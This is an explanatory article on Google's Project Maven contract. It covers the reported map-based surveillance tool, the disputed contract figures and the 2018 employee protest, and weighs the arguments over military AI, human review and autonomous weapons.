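# Google's reported "Google Earth-like" surveillance tool for Project Maven

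## Project Maven, Google's contract and how it became public

On 1 June 2018 the technology news site Gizmodo reported, based on internal Google emails, that the company planned to build a "Google-earth-like" surveillance tool for the Pentagon. According to Quartz's summary of the report, a user could click on a building and "see everything associated with it", and could monitor vehicles, people and large crowds across an entire undisclosed city.

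The Pentagon started Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in April 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence. Google began working on it in September 2017 through another company's contract. The public learned of Google's role only in March 2018, after the company's employees had started arguing about it among themselves.

### More video than analysts

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Gregory Allen (2017), then an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of it. After a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, analysts could rewind the feed to see who had planted it and where they had come from. But most of their work was counting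 cars or people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a PowerPoint slide. Nobody looked at most of the data. Adding 1,000 analysts was "neither realistic nor feasible", according to Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), an article on a speech by Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer who became Maven's director.

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, founded the programme on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work first ordered the team to field technology that would "augment or automate" the analysis of drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to start with object detection, classification and alerts, and deliver in 90-day sprints. If the sprints succeeded, Work wanted similar technology in other areas of defence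 intelligence, so the programme's remit was already wide enough for something like the map tool.

Work had seen a demonstration before signing. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, the idea came from Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon. A colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, which was enough to impress Work.

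Cukor ran Maven day to day until late 2021. Shanahan held the title of director because Work's memo assigned it to Shanahan's post in the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence. The team began with six people, and according to Allen, none of them was an AI expert.

### What the software had to do

Object detection software finds things such as vehicles or people in an image and labels each with a class. To build it, people first mark and name the objects in a large set of images by hand. A program called a neural network then trains on these examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels are close to the human ones. It can then output a position and a class for each object it finds in new video frames. The analyst sees the result on screen as a labelled box around a truck or, in the 2017 demonstration, as a white dot.

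Maven's first list had 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, an article from the summer of 2017. Allen reported that people had labelled more than 150,000 images by December and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January, because a detector has to cope with different altitudes, camera angles and image resolutions. A detector can find a car in a frame, but it cannot by itself determine whether the same car was there an hour earlier or whose house it stopped at.

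Cukor's stated goal was to enable one analyst to do two or three times as much work. He also told the industry audience that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Allen explained that the Pentagon chose drone video because outside experts had advised it to start with a narrow problem in which lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous.

*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, gives a less modest account: Cukor and his backers wanted from the start to use AI to target people and objects, and sorting footage was only the ostensible aim. Manson interviewed Cukor years later, when Maven had become a targeting system, and hindsight may have made the story more coherent. But Manson also talked to hundreds of other people, and Allen, who was enthusiastic about the programme, had pointed out in 2017 that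 drone surveillance can help determine whether a person is liable to attack. It seems safest to say that Maven's first product was a counting aid and that its leaders had larger plans for it.

The first algorithms reached analysts in December 2017, and Allen wrote that month that users had praised them strongly. According to Kraus's account of Manson's later reporting, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and more than half of Maven's detections were wrong even after the operators changed their minds about it. Google's work was probably not in that first release, because the company planned for Air Force analysts to start testing its technology in June 2018.

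### How Google got the work

Maven's officers openly sought the technology industry's help. Cukor said in the summer of 2017 that the Pentagon could assemble the AI it needed only with "commercial partners alongside us". Shanahan joked at a conference that Google did not tell the military what it had, "unless anyone from Google wants to whisper in my ear later". The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reported the remark after Google's involvement in Maven became known.

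Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet until early 2018, also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. In *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo reporters Conger and Cameron cited meeting minutes describing an "advisory role" for the board's members on Maven. They did not report that Schmidt was involved in choosing Google.

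The best account of the sale is a September 2017 email chain, which The Intercept obtained and described in *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, called the competition a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". Amazon was among the bidders. On 24 September Fei-Fei Li, chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, wrote that Google was "close to getting MAVEN", so the award presumably came at the very end of the month. That timing fits the 18-month contract, which was due to expire in March 2019.

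Google worked on Project Maven as a partner under ECS Federal, a Virginia technology contractor that held the contract with the Pentagon. Black told colleagues that the terms prevented press releases "without our mutual consent" and that the Defense Department "will not say anything about Google without our approval". The Intercept concluded that Google had sought to conceal its role. Working through a prime contractor is weak evidence of this, since many technology firms reach the Pentagon that way, and a Pentagon spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the department did not name contractors on Maven, as with other defence programmes. The publicity terms are better evidence because they gave Google a say over what the Defense Department could disclose.

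Maven itself was not secret. On 24 October 2017 it held an industry day in Maryland, where, according to Air University, Shanahan discussed progress and partnerships with over 300 people from companies and universities. By then he had met 50 members of Google's Maven team at a company lab. On 27 October, a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would use its product.

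### What the emails said about publicity

Black and Li both expected trouble if the story came out badly, but they had different ideas about how to prevent it. Black warned that Google's involvement "will eventually get out", if only because outsiders could request contracting records under the Freedom of Information Act, and asked, "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?" Black even thought the resulting "buzz" might help.

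Li also wanted to publicize the deal. In the email of 24 September, which Gizmodo published and Quartz quoted, Li suggested presenting it as ordinary cloud computing (storage, networks, security) and urged colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". Such an announcement would have been misleading, because AI was the main purpose of the contract. Li explained that the subject was "red meat to the media" and that reporters might take up the theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons". When the New York Times published part of the email in 2018, Li reaffirmed a commitment to "human-centric AI" and said that this ruled out work on weapons.

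Google's sales team noted in September that it had no press plan, and the company still had not announced the contract when reporters discovered it in March.

### Nine million, fifteen million or 250 million

When the contract became public, Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, told a company meeting that it was "only" for $9 million. The emails contain larger figures, which do not all measure the same thing.

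| Amount | What it covered | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | Google's contract | Greene, to employees in 2018; the New York Times reported it |
| $15 million | Google's share over 18 months | Black, September 2017; The Intercept published it |
| $25–30 million | The whole deal, including other companies' shares | Black, same email |
| $250 million a year | Budgeted "spend" as the programme grew | Black, same email |

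Google did not explain the gap between the $9 million Greene gave employees and the $15 million in the sales team's summary, and a spokesperson declined to discuss the emails in detail. Greene may have had a yearly figure in mind, since $15 million over 18 months comes to $10 million a year, or may have counted only money already committed, but both explanations are guesses.

It is less clear what the $250 million refers to. Black wrote, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, and later described it as a potential annual contract (The Intercept, 2019). Quartz, following Gizmodo, likewise wrote that the contract could grow to $250 million. But "budgeted" "spend" sounds like the customer's money, and "the program" most naturally means Maven. On that reading, Black was telling colleagues how large Maven's total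 annual budget would become, and Google would be competing for a share of it.

Maven's later budgets support this second reading. Allen put the programme's cost at about $70 million at the end of 2017, and the Pentagon added $100 million in the spring of 2018. The Intercept cited that addition to support its own interpretation, although the money went to Maven, not Google. According to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, the programme received $221 million in fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon requested $250 million for fiscal 2021. The request almost exactly matches Black's figure, but it was for all of Maven's contractors together. For Google alone to earn that much, its yearly income from Maven would have had to grow 25-fold and take up the entire budget.

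Google still had high hopes on either reading. Black linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently referring to JEDI, a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Conger and Cameron noted that Amazon and Microsoft already sold cloud services for secret data and Google did not. Maven was helping Google change that, because the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" its security certification, which Black called "priceless".

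### Who revealed what

The facts reached the public in pieces over three months, and later retellings often run them together.

- On 6 March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Maven, after employees had discussed the project on an internal mailing list the week before. Google replied that it was supplying open-source software for "non-offensive uses only". The Intercept followed the same day with the ECS Federal arrangement.
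- On 30 May the New York Times published a long account of the dispute inside Google, drawing on internal emails. Fortune (2018), writing that day, singled out Li's warning about "AI weapons". The $9 million figure also came from the Times.
- On 31 May The Intercept published Black's figures, the terms on press releases and an internal timeline of the work.
- On 1 June Gizmodo reported that Google would not renew the contract, and published emails describing the map tool.

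The Intercept (2018) confirmed on 1 June that Google would not renew the contract, and credited Gizmodo with the news. By then, several thousand employees had signed a letter against the work and about a dozen had resigned.

The evidence for the map tool therefore comes from Gizmodo's emails. The emails that The Intercept described on 31 May concern money and secrecy, and its timeline covers the progress of the work. The passages it published don't mention clicking on buildings. The Intercept (2019) used the phrase "click on a building" in a February 2019 article on the crowd workers who had labelled images for Google, but the phrase had already been in print for eight months. The article's new evidence was that Google had sent out images from wide-area cameras for labelling in October 2017, within weeks of winning the contract.

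## What Google was building: the public account, the emails and later reporting

Google publicly described its Maven work as software for recognising objects in images. Emails between Google managers, and Katrina Manson's interviews years later, describe a larger project, a map on which an analyst could click on a building to see what had happened there. Both descriptions can be true, because Google planned to deliver object detection first and was already considering harder tasks. But nobody would have guessed from Google's public statement alone that it was planning a map tool.

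### Google's public description

In March 2018 a Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was providing "open source TensorFlow APIs that can assist in object recognition" on unclassified data. TensorFlow is Google's open-source software for building machine-learning models, and its APIs are the commands programmers use to work with it. The spokesperson said the technology would flag images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". After employees wrote a letter against the work, Google said that Maven was a "well-publicized DoD project" and that the company was working on one part of it, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project*.

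The software was open source, but that explained little about the contract, because the Pentagon could have downloaded TensorFlow for free without one. TensorFlow can't recognise a truck until somebody trains a model with it, and Google was doing that work. In October 2017 it sent images to CrowdFlower, which divides labelling jobs among people online, and The Intercept reported that Google's engineers improved the workers' instructions over the following month. Gizmodo's emails showed at least 10 Google employees on the project, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). The digital-rights group EFF inferred from the employees' letter that Google was supplying expertise and engineers as well as software.

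The claim that the data was unclassified seems correct, at least for the training images. CrowdFlower's workers did not know they were working for Google or the military, and the platform had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia. The Pentagon is very unlikely to have let classified images go to such a workforce.

"Non-offensive" is harder to assess, because it describes what the military would do with the software. EFF pointed out that if the software flagged a person for review, a missile strike could follow in some cases. In an interview for The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), Manson said that many of the officers wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm, but they also intended the AI for targeting. When Manson asked one person whether strikes were part of the plan, the person replied that "the goal of the intel is to take out high-value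 targets."

### The map tool in the emails

Kate Conger wrote the Gizmodo article that made the map tool public. Quartz cited its details about clicking on a building, monitoring a whole city, and how Google's AI would analyse the city's data in "near-real time". Engadget also cited the phrase about clicking on a building and contrasted it with Google's description of the deal as small and "non-offensive".

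Neither Quartz nor Engadget quoted an explanation of what "everything associated with" a building meant. Quartz's examples were vehicles, people and crowds, which a camera can see from the air, so the tool may have recorded who and what had come and gone. It could also have included intercepted calls, informants' reports or the names of residents, which would make it much more powerful.

The Intercept also quoted the phrase, in February 2019, and attributed it to leaked documents it had obtained. So a second outlet had probably seen the wording itself, though perhaps in the same email. The Intercept described clicking on a building as a feature Project Maven was designed to offer, while Quartz and Engadget had described it as Google's plan.

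Google Earth is a program that shows satellite photographs and other map data on a globe. Military users had worked with it long before Maven. According to StrategyPage's *Google Earth Goes to War* (2007), it "revolutionized military intelligence" in 18 months by giving far more people easy access to satellite photographs. The US Army's engineering research centre and its partners spent three years building a system on it for the military's unclassified network, according to a November blog post by Google (2010). A July post by Google (2010) described how the firm BlueSpace used it to show 3D models of units moving in real time on a display for AWACS, the Air Force's radar planes.

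Showing moving objects on a Google Earth map was not new in 2017. BlueSpace's display got each unit's latitude and longitude from data feeds, whereas the map tool would have needed software to find the objects in aerial images and calculate where they were.

### What Cukor wanted from Google

Manson gave the customer's side to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Drew Cukor, Maven's chief, first wanted DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google owned, but could not get a reply. He then tried Google Brain, the company's research group, without success. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, took the work. Cukor wanted it to provide both algorithms that would find and classify objects in drone video and a user interface, "a kind of Google Earth for war", that would put coordinates on a digital map and add other intelligence to them.

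Cukor pictured the map with white dots. Manson told The Verge that each dot would come with a coordinate, the elevation, what was there and what the military knew about it. The demonstration that won over Robert Work had also used a white dot, to mark an object in a video. According to *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a user could click on a dot on Cukor's map, take the coordinate and target it. Manson called this an "everything app that Google was meant to make" and said the idea was controversial within the Maven team. The military already had many digital maps, but Cukor wanted one with AI in it.

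His frustration with the existing tools went back to Afghanistan in 2001. Kraus relates that Cukor worked there with a computer loaded with Google Earth, Microsoft Office and in-house military software, keeping the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel and drawing their connections in PowerPoint. (Google released a program called Google Earth only in 2005, so this was probably a forerunner.)

Manson's account supports the emails on the main point, that Google's job included a map interface as well as detection. The shared comparison with Google Earth is weaker support than it seems, because Manson was speaking eight years after Gizmodo's article, and on NPR's Fresh Air she used the same comparison for the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built later. The emails, as Quartz summarised them, focus on monitoring a city, whereas Cukor wanted coordinates that the military could act on, though one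 database could serve both purposes.

### How a click on a building could work

Nobody has published Google's design. The steps below explain how a tool of this kind works in general.

1. An aircraft films the city. With each frame it records the time, its own position and altitude, and the direction in which the camera is pointing.
2. Detection software draws a labelled box around each object in the frames and gives it a confidence score. Engineers choose the score below which the software discards a box: a low cut-off lets in more false objects, and a high one loses more real ones.
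3. Georeferencing converts the object's position in the image into coordinates on the ground. The software calculates a line from the camera through that point in the image and finds where the line meets the ground.
4. Tracking links detections of the same object from one frame to the next. A common method is to predict where each car will be in the next frame and match it with the nearest detection. The result is a path with a start and an end.
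5. A database stores each path with its coordinates, times and class, and a link to the original video. It indexes the paths by location, so that a search for one spot does not have to go through the whole city.
6. The analyst clicks on the map. The software looks up the outline of the building there and returns every path that started, stopped or ended at it. The analyst can then follow a path to its other end, which may be another building.

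Small errors in georeferencing can put a car at the wrong house. Over flat ground, a camera at height *h* that looks down at an angle θ below the horizontal points at a spot a horizontal distance *h* / tan θ away. If the recorded angle is off by a small error of ε radians, the calculated position is off by about *h*ε / sin² θ. From 5,000 metres up, at an angle of 30 degrees, an error of a tenth of a degree shifts the car's calculated position by about 35 metres. Software can reduce the error by matching the video to satellite photographs with known coordinates.

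Tracking depends on steady detection, which early Maven software did not provide. It assessed each still image separately and might find an object in one and miss it in the next, so its labels flickered on and off, as Manson told Hendrix. The operators found this distracting. During any gap, tracking software could also lose the car or continue its path with a different one.

### A worked example: 100 visits to one house

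Suppose, using invented numbers, that the map tool lists 100 vehicle visits to one house over a month, and that a vehicle was really there in half of them. The tool also links each vehicle's track to a starting point, and 80% of those links are right. If the two kinds of error are independent, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the recorded visits are right, or 40 out of 100. In the other 60, the tool mistook a shed or a shadow for a vehicle, or linked a real vehicle to the wrong starting point. If the analyst follows the vehicles through one more link of the same quality, the number of correct records falls to 32.

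The errors may well not be independent. If the links fail only where the detection was wrong, 50 of the 100 visits are right, but if they fail only where the detection was right, only 30 are right. Errors can also repeat. If the software mistakes the same shadow for a car every afternoon, the house will appear to have a regular visitor, and another month of video will only make the pattern look more convincing.

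By Kraus's account, Maven's early software was wrong more than half the time, so assuming that half of the detections are right is generous. At Kraus's error rate, with the same track links, fewer than 40 of the 100 visits would be right. His figure covers false detections but not the objects that the software missed, and there is no evidence that the algorithms were Google's. Kraus also writes that the technology improved in 2018, and that Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019.

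Errors like these do more harm in a searchable record than in labels on a video. An analyst watching the video can see that a box surrounds empty road and ignore it, but a false visit in a database looks like a real one until someone opens the clip. The analyst might never open it, since the tool is meant to spare analysts from watching all that video.

The map tool would also have changed the questions analysts could ask. In May 2017 Jack Shanahan described Maven's goal as "finding the juicy parts where there's activity and then labeling the data", according to *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022). That would help analysts get through video they already had a reason to watch. With the map tool, they could start from an address and search past footage, including the movements of people whom nobody had suspected when the aircraft filmed them. The tool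 would in effect have done in advance, for every building in the city, what analysts in Iraq did when they rewound the feed after a roadside bomb.

### A narrow first delivery and a wider plan

An internal Google timeline that The Intercept obtained largely reconciles the accounts. Google's staff wrote in it that they would focus first on detecting and classifying some kinds of object, with "(limited) tracking", and were considering how to address the customers' interest in "more challenging use-cases". They also recorded continual work with the military to improve the product, including its user interface.

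The planned first product was therefore close to what Google described in March 2018, and a spokesperson could truthfully call it a pilot for object recognition. But the statement left out the tracking and the work on an interface, and it did not indicate that Google was considering anything beyond the pilot. In their article, Conger and Cameron went further and wrote that Maven gave the Pentagon the ability to track individuals as they came and went from different locations.

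The map tool fits the description "more challenging use-cases", although the passage The Intercept published does not mention it. Quartz and Engadget gave no date for the email about the tool, so the spokesperson may have omitted a plan that was still active or one that Google had dropped before March 2018.

### Whose idea it was, and how far it got

Quartz wrote that Google "pitched" the tool, while Manson says that Cukor went looking for someone to build it. Both could be right, since companies usually pitch what they think the customer wants, and Google had spent five months competing for the contract. The idea more likely came from Cukor. In its timeline, Google attributes the wish for harder tasks to the customers, and The Intercept described being able to click on a building as a goal of Maven. But Cukor was one of Manson's main sources, and he may remember the idea as more his own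 than it was.

It is unclear how far Google got. Manson told Hendrix that Google Cloud "start[ed] to provide" what Cukor hoped would be the interface, and told Bateman that Google "was meant to make" it. Together, these phrases suggest the work was unfinished. The timeline shows that a user interface existed or was in development by late 2017, but it may have been only a screen for viewing labelled video. Neither Manson's interviews nor the published accounts of the emails mention anyone using a working map tool.

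The city is also unknown. Quartz called it "undisclosed", which could mean the emails did not name it or that Gizmodo chose not to. It may have been a city in a war zone or an American city over which Google could test the software.

The evidence about the sensors is better. An ordinary drone camera covers too small an area to watch a whole city. Wide-area motion imagery, the technology behind the pictures that Google sent to CrowdFlower, uses an array of cameras to film many blocks at once, but in less detail. (The Intercept called them satellite images, but aircraft normally carry these cameras.) ECS, the prime contractor, later listed wide-area imagery, ordinary video and radar among the data that its Maven algorithms could handle. The map tool would probably have used wide-area cameras, though Google may have wanted the labelled images for a separate detector.

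The Pentagon has documents that might settle these questions. In early 2018, a reporter for The Intercept (2019) requested records of Google's work on Maven under the Freedom of Information Act. The Pentagon found 5,000 pages and refused to release any of them. It said some contained trade secrets, internal deliberations or personal information, but it withheld the whole set under a law that protects "critical infrastructure security information". Lisa Hershman, the Pentagon's acting chief management officer, argued in a December 2018 memo that information about Maven, even in isolated pieces, would help an adversary find weaknesses in the military's AI and would endanger lives.

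The Intercept objected that the law mostly concerns physical things such as explosives, hazardous chemicals and pipelines. Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, thought it "doubtful" that the department had nothing it could release, and called the blanket exemption "the path of least resistance". Hershman's argument would apply equally to a simple object detector, so the refusal is not evidence that the map tool existed.

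The Pentagon has since deleted public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million Maven contract with ECS Federal for drone and satellite surveillance, according to Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*. A defense official cited national security exceptions in the federal procurement rules to justify the deletions.

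## The employees' case against the work, and the replies

The Google employees who protested in 2018 objected to their company's work on military drone video. Gizmodo did not report the map tool until 1 June, the day Diane Greene of Google Cloud told staff that the company would not renew the contract, so the tool cannot have started the protest. It still matters to the employees' arguments because it was closer to what they feared than to what Google had described.

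### From an internal post to 4,600 signatures

Some employees had objected months before the public heard of the contract. An organiser using the pseudonym Kim told Tarnoff (2018), in *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon*, that the dissent began around September 2017, when Google won the contract. A group from several parts of the company, including Google Brain and DeepMind, raised their concerns with Greene and through official channels. According to Kim, the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed those concerns.

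In late February 2018 the argument spread through the company. Conger and Cameron wrote that it took place on an internal mailing list, while Kim remembered a post on an internal social network. According to an article on the AI Now Institute's website, the engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post. Greene told the critics that the project was strictly non-offensive, and they then wrote a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

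The employees asked Pichai to cancel the project and to announce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Their letter, printed in full in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, describes Maven as "a customized AI surveillance engine" that would detect vehicles in wide-area imagery and "track their motions". The employees did not mention the map, and may not have known about it, but they described the tracking more fully than Google's spokesperson had.

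By Kim's account, the letter got 100 signatures on the first night and 1,000 within a day. At a company meeting that day, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid such work asked what voice employees had besides the question period. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, answered roughly that being allowed to ask was their voice, and that few companies would permit it. Kim thought almost everyone found this tone deaf, and said another 500 or 600 people signed that day and 1,000 more the next.

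Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported more than 3,100 signatures on 4 April. Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 in mid-May, and Reuters' *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018) reported more than 4,600 on 1 June. About two-thirds of the signatories had therefore signed by early April, when they knew little except that Google was helping to analyse drone video.

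Managers held three two-hour meetings on Maven, for the American, European and Asian offices. In an interview with Tarnoff, Kim listed revelations that damaged employees' trust in managers. One was a Defense One article of 12 April that linked Maven to Google's bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract, after managers had called Maven a one-off. Kim also listed the $250 million figure and the "Google Earth–style interface", but the press published those too late to have helped the campaign much.

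Gizmodo reported in mid-May that about a dozen employees had resigned, and Reuters's source counted at least 13 by 1 June. Drones were one reason, but several also told Gizmodo that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. An ethics policy that staff had expected within weeks had still not appeared. One employee who resigned said, "if I can't recommend people join here, then why am I still here?"

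Tarnoff writes in the introduction to the interview that "dozens" resigned, but Reuters's source counted "at least 13." That leaves room for a few more, but even two dozen would mean the source had missed almost half of them. The smaller number is more credible because Gizmodo's sources had described an internal document in which the people leaving explained their decisions. Many more employees stayed and protested. Over 700 joined an internal group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, and some were planning a public rally in San Francisco in July.

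Academics joined in mid-May with an open letter organised by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group founded by researchers worried about autonomous weapons. The letter opened with more than 90 signatures, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and had nearly 300 by 15 May, according to The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018). ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* gives a count of 1,179 on 25 June. The signatories included Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google co-founder Larry Page's doctoral work at Stanford. Kim believed the letter put great pressure on Fei-Fei Li, also a Stanford professor.

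### Whether Google should work for the military at all

The employees' letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." A pacifist would reject the contract on that principle alone. Conger told PBS News Hour that some employees opposed all military work, while others thought AI made this contract particularly risky.

For people who aren't pacifists, the better argument is about what kind of company Google is. In a piece for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Peter Asaro, who wrote the academics' letter with Lilly Irani and Lucy Suchman, asked whether "a global company with intimate access to the lives of billions" should strengthen one country's military dominance. His point applies to Google's staff as well as its users, since an engineer in Zurich had not joined the company to serve the US military. Kim said many of the campaign's supporters came from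 parts of the world where the American military had been "extremely destructive".

Robert Work, Maven's founder, replied at a conference in June 2018 that refusing to help also harms people. According to Breaking Defense (2018), he accepted that the software might lead to "us taking a shot" but said it might also save "500 Americans or 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians". He said the employees had created "an enormous moral hazard to themselves", apparently meaning that people who withhold help share the blame for deaths it would have prevented.

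A broader argument for helping is that the American military answers to an elected government and protects Google's American employees. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, told the Center for Public Integrity that the military would use AI whether or not Google took part. Without the industry's best people, he said, the Pentagon would pay "somebody who is far less capable" to build a worse product, and its mistakes could endanger soldiers.

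This gives an engineer a reason to help, but it is harder to show that the engineer has a duty to. Joshua Marcuse, who directed the Defense Innovation Board, said of outside experts that "they have to choose to work with us", and Pentagon officials contrasted this with China, which can conscript its experts. The freedom to refuse is part of what makes the American system worth defending. Lynch's warning also depends on how good Google's replacements would be. More than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over the work, but his worry was that such firms lacked the best AI engineers.

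Defence officials also accused Google of inconsistency over China. Work made the charge at the June conference covered in Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). In November General Joe Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said sharing intellectual property with the Chinese was "synonymous" with sharing it with their military. Pichai told Congress the next month that Google had experimented with a censored search engine for China but had no plans to launch it. The charge embarrasses a company that says it acts on principle, but the employees who signed the letter had not set its China policy. If Dunford was right, Google also had a reason to do less in China.

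### Non-offensive software and human review

Greene had assured employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" and would not launch weapons. They replied that the assurance ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", since the military could easily use the software to assist with such tasks once Google delivered it.

C4ISRNET gave an example of how software labeled "non-offensive" could still support an attack. Better image analysis might warn a patrol of an ambush, but the same software might also help commanders attack a camp when few guards were on duty. Because Google had built on open-source code, the Pentagon could go on developing a trained detector as it chose.

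The academics tied the work to "signature strikes", in which the military targets people because of patterns in their behaviour, often without knowing who they are. They pointed out that the United States had been known to count all adult men in an area as militants. A detector that correctly labels a man as a person does not change that rule. The map tool would have strengthened this objection, because analysts infer such patterns from material like a searchable history of visits to a building.

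Google replied that the software flagged images for a human to review. Sources familiar with the programme told the Center for Public Integrity that the algorithms did not select targets or order strikes. Human review is a safeguard against false labels if the reviewer has time to look. It does not help with objects the software failed to flag, and it does not address the employees' main point that a correct label could contribute to a killing they considered wrong.

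Human reviewers can also come to approve an algorithm's conclusions out of habit. Kraus relates that an officer in Manson's book described agreeing with them in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That was years later, so it is weak evidence of how Air Force analysts would have treated Google's product in 2018. But it does show that a promise of human review means little without some idea of how long the reviewer spends looking.

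### The trust of Google's users

The employees warned that the contract would "irreparably damage" Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. They quoted the company's own values to Pichai: "every one of our users is trusting us." People give Google their email, photographs and daily movements, and may be less willing to if they think of it as a military contractor. The academics went further and worried about "possible integration" of this personal data with military surveillance and the use of that data in targeted killing.

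The evidence favours Google on the narrower fear, that it had supplied user data to Maven. The employees themselves wrote that Maven's imagery came from "US government drones", and neither letter offered evidence that Google had supplied user data. But Google's published statements did not quite rule this out. Its spokesperson said in March that the project involved "unclassified data", which would also describe much of what Google knows about its users. Google would have given up little by promising to keep user data out of Maven if the project used only drone video.

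Such a promise would not have settled the wider worry about trust. Someone living under American drones might reasonably distrust a company that helps to analyse the drones' video, wherever the video comes from. The employees had no figures for how many users would leave. The resignations support their warning about talent, but only about a dozen people resigned.

### From labelled video to autonomous weapons

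The academics' longer-term fear was that Maven would lead to weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding. They thought commanders who came to see the algorithms as reliable would be tempted to reduce human review and eventually remove it. Citing Defense One, they added that the Pentagon planned to extend Maven from a small surveillance drone to the larger Predator and Reaper, then to Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras that could view entire towns. It also planned to put image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones. The academics thought autonomous killing would then be "just a short step away".

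Maven's leaders denied that the software would choose targets, though Drew Cukor's denial, that AI would not be selecting them "any time soon", left the longer term open. Pentagon policy didn't forbid autonomous weapons either. It called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that officials themselves found confusing, and required three senior officials to conduct a review before the department bought any weapon that a computer could direct to kill. The department had never carried out such a review by the time the Center for Public Integrity reported on the policy, after Google's withdrawal.

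Work himself called Maven "a pathfinder", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*, and said that the Pentagon had picked "the absolute least objectionable thing". This was a fair defence of the first product. It also conceded that more objectionable things might follow. According to meeting notes from October 2017 that Reuters saw, a defence official told Google that he wanted "a built-in AI capability" in everything the department fielded in future. (Reuters identified him as Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defense, but Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, had met Google's team by then and may have been the one speaking.)

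Manson's later reporting largely vindicates the critics about the intentions behind Maven. She told Hendrix that Maven's staff were trying "even at the beginning" to put AI on drones, and perhaps on missiles, and that campaigners' concerns about this were "well-founded". Work told her that, for him, AI had always been about autonomy, both in software that finds targets and matches weapons to them and in machines that cross the front line ahead of soldiers. At the time, officials were saying publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting.

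The critics were less accurate about speed. The Pentagon later tried to put Maven's algorithms on drones meant to recognise Chinese ships, but the effort went badly. Spray on a camera lens could make the software lose a ship, and the drone makers preferred their own programs. The targeting system Manson studied in 2023 and 2024 was much more automated than what Google's employees heard about in 2018, but still well short of what the academics feared. Computers were replacing people at three of six points in the decision and working under human supervision at a fourth. A human still made the final decision to strike.

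### Whether better detection saves civilians

Google said in April 2018 that the technology was "intended to save lives". Capt. Sean Heritage, of the Pentagon's technology outreach unit, said Maven was "focused on minimizing collateral damage". If these claims were true, the employees' moral case would be much weaker, because refusing to help would leave civilians in danger.

A member of the Maven team later made this accusation about the drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. He wrote on LinkedIn that those "ten Afghan civilians would have been alive" if the effort to put AI on military drone feeds had not been delayed, and he blamed Google's resistance for the delay. According to Kraus, Maven had not assisted the strike.

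The accusation holds only if Google's withdrawal delayed Maven and the crew would not have fired without that delay. The Intercept (2021) reported that the crew watched Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, run errands for several hours. When he loaded water containers into his car, they thought he was preparing a suicide bombing. An object detector might have labelled the man, the car and the containers correctly without correcting that mistake. A person quoted in another article by The Intercept (2021) said that such incidents almost always come from "an intelligence assessment problem".

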